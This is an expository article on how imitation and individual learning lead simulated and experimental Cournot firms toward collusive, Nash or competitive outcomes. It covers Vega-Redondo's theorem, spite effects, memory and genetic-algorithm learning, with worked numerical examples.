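# How imitation and learning from one's own experience lead groups of learning agents to different outcomes

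## Two ways to learn and the market used to compare them

Agents learn individually when they change their behaviour based only on their own past actions and payoffs, and socially when they change it based on what other agents did and, usually, what those agents earned. Economists and computer scientists compare the two in groups whose members interact repeatedly, such as firms that sell in one market or programs that set prices. The same group playing the same game can get quite different results depending on how its members learn. Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, argued that the difference between the two kinds of learning is essential and affects which computational tools economists should choose for their simulations.

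A grower who sells strawberries at a Saturday market has to decide each week how many crates to pick. With individual learning, she records how many crates she brought and how much she earned, and leans towards the number that has earned her the most. With social learning, in the form economists call imitate-the-best, she finds the grower who earned the most that day and picks as many crates the next week as that grower did. Individual learning requires her to observe only her own crates and earnings, while imitate-the-best requires her to observe everyone's. Neither method requires her to know how buyers respond to price.

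If each grower sold in a separate town with similar customers, the choice between the two methods would hardly matter. A grower could do well by bringing as many crates as the top earner, and copying would save her some weeks of trial and error. When they all sell on a single square, every crate lowers the price they all receive. Her neighbour may earn the most because he brings the most while the others hold back, and if she matches him, the price drops for both of them. She can no longer infer from his earnings what she would earn by doing the same. *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory* distinguishes the two methods by which profits a firm compares. An imitating firm compares its profit with its rivals' in the same period, while a firm learning from experience compares its own profits across periods. The two comparisons can favour opposite actions, but only where one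 agent's action changes another's payoff.

### Four firms and three outcomes

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described the standard model of such a market in 1838. In a Cournot market each firm chooses a quantity, and the total quantity sets one price for all. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, built a version for the laboratory with four identical firms. The price is 100 minus the total quantity, and never falls below zero. Each unit costs 1 to make, however many units a firm produces, so marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) is always 1. A firm's profit is therefore its quantity times the price minus 1, or

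profit = (99 − total quantity) × own quantity.

The first case is the collusive outcome, in which the four firms act as one and maximise their joint profit. That profit is (99 − total) × total, which is largest when total output is half of 99, or 49.5. Each firm makes 12.375 units, the price is 50.5, and each earns 49.5 × 12.375 = 612.6.

When all four firms make 12.375 each, every firm is tempted to cheat by making more. A firm's best response is the quantity that earns it the most profit, given what the others make. In this market, it equals half of (99 minus the others' total). The other three make 37.125 in total, so the best response is 30.9. Switching to that quantity raises a firm's profit from 612.6 to 957.1 and cuts the profit of each of the other three to 382.9.

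At the Nash outcome, every firm is making a best response to the rest, so no firm can raise its profit by changing only its own quantity. If all four firms make the same quantity q, then q must equal half of (99 − 3q), which gives 5q = 99 and q = 19.8. The total is 79.2, the price is 20.8, and each firm earns 19.8 × 19.8 = 392.0.

In the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome, price equals marginal cost. A price of 1 requires a total output of 99, or 24.75 per firm. Each unit sells for exactly what it cost to make, so profit is 0. Firms would choose this output if each ignored its own effect on the price. Copying the highest earner also tends to lead to this outcome, as later sections explain.

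*Modelling Cournot Games as Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Taywade, Harrison and Bagh, 2022) gives the formulas for any number of identical firms and any straight-line demand. The collusive total output is always half the competitive total. With n firms, the Nash total is n/(n + 1) of the competitive total, which is two thirds with two firms, four fifths with four and about 99% with a hundred. The Nash and competitive outcomes are therefore easiest to tell apart in a market with few firms.

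### What a firm has to know

Best response can also serve as a learning rule, in which a firm produces each period the quantity that would have been most profitable against the other firms' total output in the previous period. It fits neither family neatly, since the firm observes its rivals' total output but never their profits. According to Huck and colleagues, the firm must know the demand and cost conditions and the other firms' total output last period, and must be able to calculate its best response. Imitate-the-best requires only a list of each firm's quantity and profit from the last period. Huck and colleagues add that imitation makes more sense if the firm also knows that conditions are stable and the same for everyone. A firm has little reason to copy a rival whose costs are half its own.

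Riechmann (2006), in *Cournot or Walras?*, traced the apparent difference between social and individual learning to this gap in demands. On that account, firms need a great deal of information to learn the Nash quantity, and the two kinds of learner differ in how rational they are. The argument works well for a firm that calculates best responses, but less well for the grower with her notebook, who knows less than the imitator does. The programs that Taywade and colleagues tested are in her position. Each receives only its own reward after each choice, has no information about demand or rivals, and does not even need information about its own costs. Noise makes learning difficult for such a program, because its rivals are experimenting at the same time and the same quantity can bring a good profit one week and a poor one the next.

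### Whose welfare

So far "better" has meant better for the firms, but buyers rank the three outcomes in the opposite order. Economists measure the buyers' gain as the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. With this demand curve, that gain is half the square of the total quantity.

| Outcome | Quantity per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Profit of all four | Buyers' gain | Firms and buyers together |
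|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 12.375 | 50.5 | 612.6 | 2,450.3 | 1,225.1 | 3,675.4 |
| Nash | 19.8 | 20.8 | 392.0 | 1,568.2 | 3,136.3 | 4,704.5 |
| Competitive | 24.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4,900.5 | 4,900.5 |

The competitive outcome is the worst of the three for firms and the best for buyers, and it gives the largest total of profit and buyers' gains. At any higher price, some buyers go without a unit they value at more than its production cost of 1. In *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007) found it paradoxical that profit-seeking firms could drift to the competitive outcome when they all prefer the Nash outcome. Because that drift benefits buyers, a competition authority would prefer a learning rule that erodes firms' margins to one that protects them.

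That defence of low profits depends on there being buyers, so it fails for common-pool resources. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a paper on overuse by groups of language-model agents, describes these as shared resources that regenerate over time and are hard to exclude anyone from, such as fisheries, aquifers and grazing pastures. The mathematics is close to that of Cournot markets. *Joint Production Games and Share Functions* (Cornes and Hartley, 2000) puts Cournot markets and open-access resources in one class of games, in which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and the sum of everyone's actions. *Stochastic Dynamics in Game Theory* goes further and treats the Cournot game and the "tragedy of the commons" as a single example, in which each player earns their own use times a value that shrinks as total use grows.

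Villena and Zecchetto (2011), in *Subject-specific Performance Information can worsen the Tragedy of the Commons*, set up such a game for groups of eight people. Each round, each person divided 30 tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return per token fell as the group put more in. The group gains most when its members put a total of 72 tokens into the shared investment. At the Nash outcome they put in 128. At the open-access outcome, the counterpart of the competitive one, they put in 144, and the shared investment then returns no more per token than the private one. Villena and Zecchetto measure efficiency as the group's gain from the resource as a share of the largest possible gain. Efficiency is 100% when the group puts in 72 tokens, 39.5% at the Nash outcome and 0% at the open-access outcome.

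The same measure gives the four Cournot firms 64% at their Nash outcome (392.0 out of 612.6). The commons does worse only because it has eight users instead of four. When the Cournot firms overproduce, buyers gain more than the firms lose. In the commons game, however, the harvest sells at a fixed price, so extra effort doesn't lower prices and nobody gains the missing 60.5%. The game also leaves out regrowth. In a real fishery, heavy use this year can mean fewer fish next year, and *Draining the Energy Commons* cites theoretical work in which users preserve the stock only if they give future payoffs enough weight.

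### Doing well and doing better than the others

Profits of 612.6 or 0 are absolute payoffs. A relative payoff compares an agent's payoff with those of the agents it is measured against. For two players, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, define it as one player's payoff minus the other's. One player's lead is then the other's deficit, so the two have no common interest in relative terms, even if they have many in the original game. In the four-firm market, every firm's relative payoff is zero at all three benchmarks because all four firms earn the same profit at each one. A firm that cared only about its relative payoff would therefore be indifferent between everyone earning 612.6 and everyone earning nothing.

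The game of chicken shows how much the two goals can differ. Two drivers head towards each other. In the version that Duersch and colleagues use, each gets 3 points if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose one driver follows imitate-the-best and starts by swerving. An opponent who wants the highest total swerves every time and earns 3 points a round. An opponent who wants the biggest lead goes straight in the first round and wins it by 4 to 1. The imitator then copies the winning move and goes straight from then on. If the opponent also keeps going straight, both earn 0 in every later round. Over ten rounds, this opponent earns 4 points and finishes 3 ahead, while the opponent who always swerves earns 30 and finishes level.

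Something similar happens in the four-firm market at the competitive outcome. If one firm halves its output to 12.375, the price rises to 13.375 and the firm's profit rises from 0 to 153.1. The other three, still producing 24.75 each, now earn 306.3 each. A firm that learns from its own results has reason to keep the cut because its profit rose, but a firm that compares itself with the others would count the cut as a mistake because it fell from a tie to last place.

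The reverse case is the spite effect, in which an action lowers the actor's own payoff but lowers others' payoffs more, so the actor moves up the ranking, with or without malice. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used the effect to challenge Milton Friedman's conjecture that firms survive by maximising profit. Schaffer showed that when firms have market power, a firm can outlast its profit-maximising rivals by giving up some profit in a way that hurts them more than itself. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen (2006), in *Economic Darwinism*, extended the point beyond markets. In their model, newcomers who behave in some arbitrary new way sometimes replace the lowest earners. Nobody copies anybody, but relative payoff still determines which behaviour lasts. When an activity harms others, as fishing does, its long-run level is typically even higher than at the Nash outcome.

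People can also deliberately try to earn more than their rivals. In *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, Bosch-Domènech and Vriend report one laboratory session of two-firm markets in which only the more profitable firm in each pair was paid each period, with the money split equally if profits were equal. The collusive, Nash and competitive quantities were 15, 20 and 30 per firm. In the last two periods, when the prize was ten times larger, every player chose 30. The players had a profit table, so they did not need to imitate anyone. Competitive output alone is therefore weak evidence of imitation, because players who simply want to beat the other firm can also produce it.

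The model is a useful test for learning software because a researcher can calculate all three outcomes in advance and then see which one the programs approach. The researcher can also show or hide rivals' results without changing the market, which helps separate the effect of how the programs learn from the effect of the game they play.

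## Copying the highest earner: Vega-Redondo's theorem

If every firm in a Cournot market copies the highest earner and occasionally tries a random quantity, the market ends up at the competitive outcome. The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved this in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997). The result is surprising because no firm in the model takes the price as given or wants to drive it down to marginal cost, and because the Nash outcome had seemed the natural place for such a market to settle.

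### The model

In each period every firm chooses a quantity from the same finite list, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 100, which includes the competitive quantity. Each firm then has a fixed probability of getting a chance to change its quantity. Otherwise it repeats the same quantity, which economists call inertia. A firm that gets the chance follows imitate-the-best, using only the last period's results and breaking ties at random. With a small probability ε, it makes a mistake and draws any quantity on the list. A mistake can be a slip or a deliberate experiment.

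Without mistakes, the firms would eventually all copy the same leader and stay at that quantity. It could be any quantity, such as 3 or 24.75, depending on where the firms started. Mistakes keep the market moving between these uniform states, and the theorem describes the share of time it spends in each. As ε shrinks towards zero, the share for the state where every firm produces the competitive quantity goes to 1. The competitive state is therefore the only stochastically stable one, meaning the only one that the process still occupies in the long run as mistakes become very rare.

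This theorem holds with or without inertia, but firms that play best responses can cycle without it. Four firms that start at zero and all respond at once would each jump to 49.5 units, glut the market, drop back to zero and repeat the cycle forever. Huck and colleagues proved that best responders reach the Nash outcome from any starting point if each firm changes its quantity only some of the time. In their simulations of the four-firm market, where a firm could change its quantity with probability two thirds, getting within 1% of the Nash outcome took 26.5 periods on average. The same four firms end up producing 19.8 units each under best response with inertia and 24.75 under imitation.

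### Two mistakes in the four-firm market

Suppose the four firms are at the Nash outcome, each producing 19.8 and earning 392.0, and one of them produces 24.75 by mistake. Total output rises to 84.15 and the price falls to 15.85. The firm that made the mistake now earns 367.5 and the other three earn 294.0 each. All four earn less than before, but the firm that made the mistake earns the most, so the imitators copy it. A firm that learned only from its own results would compare 367.5 with the 392.0 it earned before and go back to producing 19.8.

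The table follows the market as more firms copy.

| Firms producing 24.75 | Profit of each firm producing 24.75 | Profit of each firm producing 19.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 392.0 |
| 1 | 367.5 | 294.0 |
| 2 | 245.0 | 196.0 |
| 3 | 122.5 | 98.0 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

Whenever some firms produce 24.75 and others 19.8, those producing 24.75 earn more, so imitators producing 19.8 have a reason to switch. But each firm that switches earns less than before. Profit falls from 294.0 to 245.0 for the second firm to produce 24.75, from 196.0 to 122.5 for the third, and from 98.0 to zero for the fourth.

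The row with three firms at 24.75 also covers the opposite mistake, in which one firm at the competitive outcome cuts its output to 19.8. Its profit rises from 0 to 98.0, but the other three earn 122.5 each. An individual learner would keep the change, while an imitator would reverse it, as with the deeper cut to 12.375 in the previous section.

### Counting mistakes

The proof rests on showing that the competitive quantity wins this comparison against every other quantity, however many firms produce each. Let k of the four firms produce 24.75 and the rest produce some other quantity q. As long as the price is above zero, each firm at 24.75 is ahead of each firm at q by

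lead = (4 − k) × (24.75 − q)².

A square cannot be negative, so the lead is positive for every q other than 24.75. If the price falls to zero, firms lose 1 on every unit they sell, and the firms at q lose more because they produce more.

Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2002), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small*, set out the argument for any demand curve that slopes down. The competitive quantity is by definition the most profitable one at the competitive price. If some firms produce less than that, the price is higher, which favours whoever sells more. If some produce more, the price is lower, which favours whoever sells less. Either way the change in price helps the firm at the competitive quantity. In symbols, let q\* and p\* be the competitive quantity and price, p the price in the mixed market, and C(q) the cost of producing q. Then p(q\* − q) is greater than p\*(q\* − q), and subtracting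 the difference in costs from both sides gives

[p q\* − C(q\*)] − [p q − C(q)] > [p\* q\* − C(q\*)] − [p\* q − C(q)] ≥ 0.

The left side is the lead in the mixed market. The right side is the lead q\* would have at the competitive price, and that lead cannot be negative because q\* is the most profitable quantity at that price.

With k = 1, the inequality means that one mistake can take the market from any uniform state to the competitive one, since everyone will copy the firm that made it. With k = 3, it means that leaving the competitive state takes at least two mistakes. When ε becomes ten times smaller, the market therefore takes about ten times as long to reach the competitive state but at least a hundred times as long to leave it. Alós-Ferrer and Ania complete the proof with a theorem by the economist Glenn Ellison: if leaving a state takes more mistakes than reaching it from anywhere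 else, that state alone is stochastically stable.

Two simultaneous mistakes can be enough to move the firms away from the competitive outcome. If one firm shuts down in the same period as another expands to 30, the expanding firm earns 585.0, while the two that stayed at 24.75 earn 482.6 each. Everyone then copies the expanding firm. With all four at 30, the price is zero and each firm loses 30 a period. They can recover once one firm mistakenly cuts its output, loses less than the others and is copied.

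Firms can also approach the competitive quantity in large steps. Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025), in *Evolving Rules*, show that when all firms produce the same quantity below the competitive one, imitators will copy a range of increases, including some that overshoot it. In the four-firm market, firms at 19.8 would copy a rival that moved to any quantity between 19.8 and 39.6. A market of imitators can therefore make losses for a time before it reaches zero profit.

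### Spite and stability in small populations

By moving from 19.8 to 24.75, the firm reduced its own profit by 24.5 and each rival's by 98.0. This is the spite effect, which economists took from biology. In *Selfish and Spiteful Behavior in an Evolutionary Model* (1970), William Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour an act that harms the animal performing it if the act harms the average member of the rest of the population more and the population is not very large. Schaffer's 1989 challenge to Friedman applied this idea to firms.

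Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everybody uses it, a newcomer with a different strategy (a mutant) cannot do better and spread. John Maynard Smith's original definition assumed an infinite population. One mutant then has no noticeable effect on anyone else, and every stable strategy is also a Nash strategy. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition to small populations. When all the players compete with one another at once, a strategy s is stable if, for every alternative s′,

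Π(s | s′, s, …, s) ≥ Π(s′ | s, s, …, s).

Here Π is a player's payoff, with the player's own strategy before the bar and the other players' strategies after it. The left side is the payoff to a player who keeps s after one other player switches to s′, and the right side is the payoff to the player who switched. The player who keeps s faces one opponent using s′, while the player who switched faces only opponents using s. The competitive quantity passes the test against 19.8, because the player who keeps it earns 122.5 and the one who switches earns 98.0. The Nash quantity fails against 24.75, because keeping it earns 294.0 and switching earns 367.5. A strategy that passes is a Nash strategy in a different game, where players care only about relative payoffs.

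The theorem requires somewhat more than resistance to a single mutant, because a strategy with that resistance might still be hard to reach from other strategies. Alós-Ferrer and Ania prove that players who imitate the highest earner and rarely make mistakes will settle on a strategy if it earns more than each alternative, however many players use each. Their proof covers every symmetric game with finitely many strategies, including games that don't describe markets.

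### Beyond markets

Many games have such a strategy. Cornes and Hartley grouped together a class of games, including Cournot markets and open-access resources, that economists call aggregative games. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, and Alós-Ferrer and Ania both extend the theorem to aggregative games in which a higher total of everyone's actions makes it less worthwhile for a player to do more. The counterpart of the competitive quantity is the aggregate-taking action, which is the best action for a player who takes the total as given and ignores their own effect on it. Schipper proves that if there is exactly one such action, imitators who make rare mistakes end up choosing it.

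In a shared fishery or pasture, for example, users at the Nash outcome ignore the harm their extra use does to others. Alós-Ferrer and Ania point out that aggregate-taking users also ignore the harm it does to their own return. Imitators in the eight-person commons game described earlier would therefore move toward the open-access outcome.

Imitation also raises spending in contests for a prize. Suppose each contestant's chance of winning equals their spending raised to a power r, divided by the sum of all contestants' spending, each raised to the same power. With n contestants, a prize worth V and r below 1, each spends (n − 1)rV/n² at the Nash outcome and rV/n under imitation. If four contestants compete for a prize of 100 and r is 0.8, each spends 15 at the Nash outcome and 20 under imitation. After subtracting their spending, the four together keep 40 of the prize at the Nash outcome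 and 20 under imitation.

The extension fails when a higher total gives each player more reason to do more. Alós-Ferrer and Ania's example is an economy in which people search for trading partners, and each person's effort pays better the harder the others search. An evolutionarily stable level of effort must still be an aggregate-taking one, but some versions of the game have an aggregate-taking level and no evolutionarily stable one. The theorem therefore applies to settings in which one player doing more gives the others less reason to do so.

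### One firm with slightly lower costs

Vega-Redondo's firms are identical. In *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) instead gave one firm a lower fixed cost, the part of a firm's cost that does not depend on how much it produces. This does not change any firm's best response. Yet they proved that, however small the difference, every uniform state on the list becomes stochastically stable if the steps between quantities are fine enough. The favoured firm can make a slightly bad move and still have the highest profit. Its rivals then copy the move because they do not realise that its lead comes from its lower fixed cost.

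In the four-firm market, a bonus of 1 per period for one firm, about a quarter of 1% of the Nash profit, is enough to produce this result when quantities move in steps of 0.01. If that firm mistakenly cuts its output by one step at the competitive outcome, it earns 0.0001 less than the others before the bonus and 0.9999 more after it. The others then copy the cut. The shortfall before the bonus grows with each further cut but always stays below 1, so a long series of such mistakes could lead all four firms down to zero output. Stochastic stability depends on how many mistakes must happen at the same time, so a path of more than two thousand single mistakes counts as easy, even though it might take an extremely long time.

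To see whether the effect also appears over a shorter time, Apesteguia and colleagues simulated three-firm markets lasting 60 periods. When firms made mistakes 10% of the time, profits, excluding the advantage itself, were 37.8% higher if one firm had an advantage than if none did. When firms made mistakes 20% of the time, profits were 35.2% higher.

The same team then ran the market with 45 students in groups of three. The collusive, Nash and competitive quantities were 20, 30 and 40 per person. Participants did not know how their payoffs depended on their choices, but after each of the 60 periods they saw what everyone in their group had chosen and earned. In eight of the fifteen groups, one member received an extra 50 points per period, which the instructions did not mention. Average output was 34.7 in those groups and 34.1 in the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant.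 In both conditions, profits were about 40% below the Nash level and the most common choice was 40.

The experiment showed no sign of the rise in profits that the simulations predicted, and the small difference in output was in the opposite direction. With seven groups in one condition and eight in the other, it could still have missed a modest effect. The competitive quantity, 40, was also the highest that participants could choose, so nobody could exceed it, and some participants may have chosen 40 only because it was the maximum. Average output was closer to the Nash quantity than to the competitive one. Still, the experiment suggests that the theorem's exact assumption about costs matters less for people than it does in the mathematics.

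### Firms that remember

In the original model, firms remember only the latest period. An imitator at the Nash outcome sees profits of 367.5 and 294.0 but does not remember that every firm earned 392.0 the period before. In *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, Carlos Alós-Ferrer has firms remember at least one earlier period as well and copy whichever quantity earned the most in any period they remember. His model also leaves out inertia, because a firm that could not change its quantity for a while might forget the profits it needed for the comparison.

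When firms remember past profits, the Nash outcome survives a single mistake. If one firm moves to 24.75 by mistake, the highest profit anyone remembers is still 392.0, so they all return to 19.8. The competitive outcome also survives a single mistake, because a firm that cuts its output to 19.8 earns more than it did before but less than its rivals earn now. Alós-Ferrer shows that when marginal cost rises with output and the steps between quantities are small, the stochastically stable states are exactly the uniform states from the Nash quantity to the competitive one. Firms can move from the competitive outcome to lower quantities indirectly. In the four-firm market, the double mistake described above could take everyone to 30, where they all lose money. If one firm then cut its output to 20, it would lose less than its rivals and less than it had lost before, so they would all follow it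 to 20.

These firms still judge a quantity by its single best result, which can mislead them. In the earlier example, a firm leaves the collusive outcome for its best response, a quantity of 30.9, and raises its profit from 612.6 to 957.1. The others copy it, the price falls to zero and each firm loses 30.9. But 957.1 remains the best result in memory, so they continue to produce 30.9. By the time they forget it, they have also forgotten the collusive profits, which are older.

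Bergin and Bernhardt (2006), in *Cooperation through Imitation*, changed both the length of memory and the way firms judge a quantity. Their firms share a record of every firm's actions and results over many periods, and they copy the action with the highest average payoff in it. In the example above, a quantity of 30.9 would average a profit of 463.1 after two periods, well below the collusive profit, so the firms would return to the collusive quantity. Bergin and Bernhardt prove that with a long enough memory the collusive outcome is the only stochastically stable one, the opposite of Vega-Redondo's result.

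The length of memory needed depends on the game. In Bergin and Bernhardt's two-firm example, each firm earns 6 if both collude and 4 if both play Nash. If only one plays Nash, it earns 7 and its rival earns 3. A memory of 14 periods is sufficient in that game. When the gain from deviating is smaller, firms need a longer memory to see that deviating lowers their profit. If one of the four firms went from 12.375 to 13, its profit would rise to 635.4, and once everyone had copied it, each would earn 611.0, only slightly less than the collusive profit. The average profit from producing 13 would stay above the collusive profit until firms had produced that quantity for at least sixteen periods. According to Bergin and Bernhardt, with only two periods of memory and small steps between quantities, the stable outputs lie strictly between the collusive and the competitive ones.

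Reaching the collusive outcome can also take a long time. In the two-firm example, a firm that tries the collusive action alone at the Nash outcome earns 3 instead of 4 and gives it up. Both firms have to try it in the same period to find out that it pays 6. Once they have found it, they need no agreement or threats to keep to it. Bergin and Bernhardt suggest that this could explain how firms come to behave like a cartel without intending to collude.

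## One genetic algorithm run on a shared pool and on separate pools

Vega-Redondo's theorem concerns firms that copy each other. To find out how much of the result comes from the copying, Vriend simulated firms that learned through a genetic algorithm, a search method that John Holland modelled on natural selection. Firms can use this method either together or alone. The market moved to the competitive outcome when all the firms shared one pool of production rules, and to the Nash outcome when each firm had its own pool. Economists who repeated the comparison got conflicting results, mostly because they scored the rules in different ways.

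### How the algorithm works

In these simulations, a rule is a quantity to produce. The program usually stores it as a string of zeros and ones. With seven digits, 0010100 means 20 units, 0011001 means 25, and the largest possible quantity is 127. The program starts with a pool of random rules and revises it repeatedly.

Before each revision, firms produce the quantities in the pool, and each rule's profit becomes its score, or fitness. The program then fills a new pool by drawing rules from the old one, and each rule's chance of being drawn is proportional to its score. Suppose that in the four-firm market of the earlier sections, two firms produce 20 and two produce 25. The price is 10 and each unit earns a profit of 9, so the firms producing 20 earn 180 each and those producing 25 earn 225 each. On every draw, each rule of 25 has a 28% chance of being drawn and each rule of 20 has a 22%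 chance. After four draws, the new pool contains on average 2.2 rules of 25 and 1.8 rules of 20.

Selection can only repeat quantities already in the pool. New ones come from crossover and mutation. In crossover, the program cuts two strings at the same random point and swaps their ends. Cutting 0010100 and 0011001 after the fourth digit gives 0010001 (17) and 0011100 (28). In mutation, the program flips single digits with a small probability. Flipping the last digit of 0010100 changes 20 to 21, while flipping the first changes it to 84.

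Arifovic (1994) interpreted these steps economically in *Genetic algorithm learning and the cobweb model*. When the pool belongs to a whole industry, each rule stands for one firm, and selection represents firms imitating successful rivals. When the pool belongs to a single firm, the rules are that firm's competing ideas about how much to produce, and the number of copies of a rule reflects the firm's confidence in it. In both cases, crossover and mutation supply new ideas.

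### One rule per firm, or a pool for each firm

Vriend's shared pool contains one rule per firm, so selection makes some firms adopt the quantities of others. With separate pools, each firm keeps many rules. It uses one each period and scores that rule by the profit it earned. Every 100 periods, the genetic algorithm revises each firm's pool using only that firm's own rules. *On Two Types of GA-Learning* (Vriend, 2002) describes this version as a genetic algorithm combined with a classifier system, a program that keeps a set of rules with a score for each.

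The two versions select rules in the same way but compare different profits. Suppose three of the four firms produce 20. The fourth earns 380 if it also produces 20 and 350 if it produces 25, but producing 25 cuts each rival's profit to 280. Producing 20 scores higher in the firm's own pool, which compares the firm's two possible profits (380 and 350), while producing 25 scores higher in a shared pool, which compares the firm's profit with its rivals' (350 and 280).

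Vallee and Yildizoglu worked out that selection in a shared pool favours a larger quantity when it raises the firm's share of total profit. This happens if the extra output raises the firm's own profit by a larger percentage than its rivals' combined profit, or lowers it by a smaller percentage. At the Nash outcome in the four-firm market, a firm that produces 1% more loses 0.01% of its profit, while each rival loses 1%. Selection in the shared pool therefore favours even tiny increases in output above the Nash level. Vriend identifies this spite effect as the cause of the difference between the two versions.

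Later work supports the shared-pool result. *Economic Modeling Using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Waltman, van Eck and colleagues, 2009) simulated four firms that shared a pool of four rules. The Nash quantity was 40 per firm and the competitive quantity was 50. The paper tested five variants of the algorithm, running each 100 times for 10,000 revisions per run. In the three variants that stored quantities as ordinary numbers, average output settled around 50.

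In the two variants that stored quantities as strings of zeros and ones, however, output settled at 47, 50 or 64, depending on the run. At 64, each firm lost 3,584 a period. A firm that cut its output to 63 would have lost less than its rivals, and they would have copied it. But 64 is stored as 1000000 and 63 as 0111111, so mutation would have had to flip all seven digits at once. Four firms at 47 would also have copied a rival that moved to 48, but that move takes five flips. Crossover could not produce either move, because the firms' strings were identical and swapping their ends left them unchanged.

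Waltman and colleagues call these extra resting points artifacts of the binary encoding, since firms do not choose their output digit by digit. Vriend and Arifovic also used binary strings, though their encodings may not have had the same resting points. Still, if a simulation stops slightly away from a benchmark, the encoding may be the reason.

### Scoring quantities that the firm did not produce

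Six years before Vriend, Arifovic tried a shared pool and separate pools and found that either could lead to the competitive outcome. Arifovic's firms sold in a cobweb market, where each firm must decide how much to produce before it knows the price. In the shared version, the pool held 30 rules, each 30 digits long, and the simulations lasted 200 periods. In the separate version, each of two, three, five or six firms had its own pool.

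With only selection, crossover and mutation, prices kept fluctuating in both versions because mutation continued to add poor rules. Arifovic added a step called election. Before a new rule could enter the pool, the program calculated what the rule would have earned at the last period's price, and admitted it only if it would have earned more than the older rules it came from. With election, the firms settled at the competitive outcome in both versions, for every combination of costs, demand, crossover rate and mutation rate that Arifovic tried.

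Judging by the prices, the separate pools almost certainly reached the competitive outcome. Arifovic took two of the sets of costs and demand from laboratory markets that the economist Charissa Wellford had run with five sellers. The competitive price was 1.12 in both, and the Nash price with five firms would have been about 1.21 in one and 1.23 in the other. In simulations with separate pools and election, the average price was always between 1.110 and 1.121. Wellford's human sellers saw only the last price and their own profits, and the price fluctuated between the competitive and Nash levels over the thirty periods of each experiment.

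Arifovic's separate pools behaved differently from Vriend's because of how the firms scored their rules. Once a firm in Arifovic's model knew the price, it scored every rule in its pool, including those it had not used, by the profit the rule would have earned at that price. These scores left out the fall in price that producing more would have caused. In the example above, a firm that produced 20 and earned 19 on each unit would give a rule to produce 25 a score of 25 × 19 = 475. The firm actually earned 380, and would have earned only 350 by producing 25.

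This was a deliberate assumption, since firms in the traditional cobweb model believe that their own output does not affect the price. To see where it leads, let p be the price, C′(q) the marginal cost at quantity q, and p′ the change in price when total output rises by one unit, which is negative. The score of a slightly larger quantity then changes, for each extra unit, by

p − C′(q) at a fixed price, and by p − C′(q) + q × p′ at the price the firm would really get.

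At the Nash outcome in the four-firm market, the first expression equals 19.8 and the second equals 0. To a firm that scores its rules at a fixed price, producing more therefore appears profitable until price equals marginal cost, even though the firm never looks at another firm.

In a market, a firm that produces more beats a rival that produces less because both sell at the same price. Here a larger quantity beats a smaller one inside a single firm's pool for the same reason, even if the firm has never produced the larger quantity. In *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, Arifovic and Maschek (2006) call this the "virtual spite-effect". They varied both the algorithm and the market, and concluded that Vriend's separate pools reached the Nash outcome because of the specific way he scored rules, together with a specific cost function.

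Vallee and Yildizoglu agree about the scoring but not about the cost function. They prove that when firms score rules at a fixed price, the competitive outcome is evolutionarily stable and the Nash outcome is not. But when a firm scores each rule by the profit it actually earned, the scores reflect the firm's own effect on the price, because its larger quantities tend to sell at lower prices.

Vallee and Yildizoglu tested this with a different cost function from Vriend's, simulating 20 firms whose marginal cost rose with output. The Nash price was 82.1 and the competitive price 74.2. They ran each version 25 times. When firms scored their rules at the last period's price, the market price quickly moved to the competitive level in every run. When firms scored rules by the profits they had earned, the price moved to the Nash level, provided the firms tried their rules often enough between revisions.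 The Nash result therefore does not depend on Vriend's cost function.

The speeds of the two versions are harder to compare, because Vallee and Yildizoglu made selection much stricter in the fixed-price version. A rule that scored 1% below the best one was 37% as likely to be selected as the best one in that version, and 99% as likely in the version with earned profits. The firms also began close to both benchmarks. Their initial rules were drawn from between 8.6 and 9.2 units, when the Nash quantity was 8.7 and the competitive quantity 9.1. The simulations therefore show which of two neighbouring outcomes attracts the firms, but give little evidence of whether firms with random initial rules would find it.

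*Convergence in the finite Cournot oligopoly with social and individual learning*, the pair's 2009 journal version, also concludes that individual learning can lead to the Nash outcome if the firms' interactions let them discover that the price falls as they produce more.

### How long to wait before revising a pool

A firm that scores its rules by the profits they earn needs time to try them. In Vallee and Yildizoglu's simulations, each firm had 20 rules. If the program revised the pool after every period, the firm had tried only one of them since the last revision. If the program waited 100 periods, as Vriend's did, and the firm chose rules at random, it used each rule about five times. Repeated trials matter because a rule's profit also depends on how much the other 19 firms produce in that period. A firm may earn more with a large quantity than with a small one only because its rivals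 produced less in the period when it tried the large one.

Vallee and Yildizoglu compared intervals of 1, 10, 50 and 100 periods between revisions. With an interval of 1, firms had difficulty reaching the Nash price however they chose among their rules. With 10, firms that favoured high-scoring rules did fairly well, while firms that chose at random did worse. With 50 or 100, both random choice and choice in proportion to score led to the Nash price. Some of the improvement may come from more experience, since every run had 300 revisions, so firms played 300 periods with an interval of 1 and 30,000 with an interval of 100.

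Firms that always used their highest-scoring rule tended to cut output too far, which pushed the price above the Nash level. Vallee and Yildizoglu attribute this to the firms overestimating how much their own output lowered the price. A firm that rarely uses its other rules has little chance to correct a score that one of them got in an unusual period.

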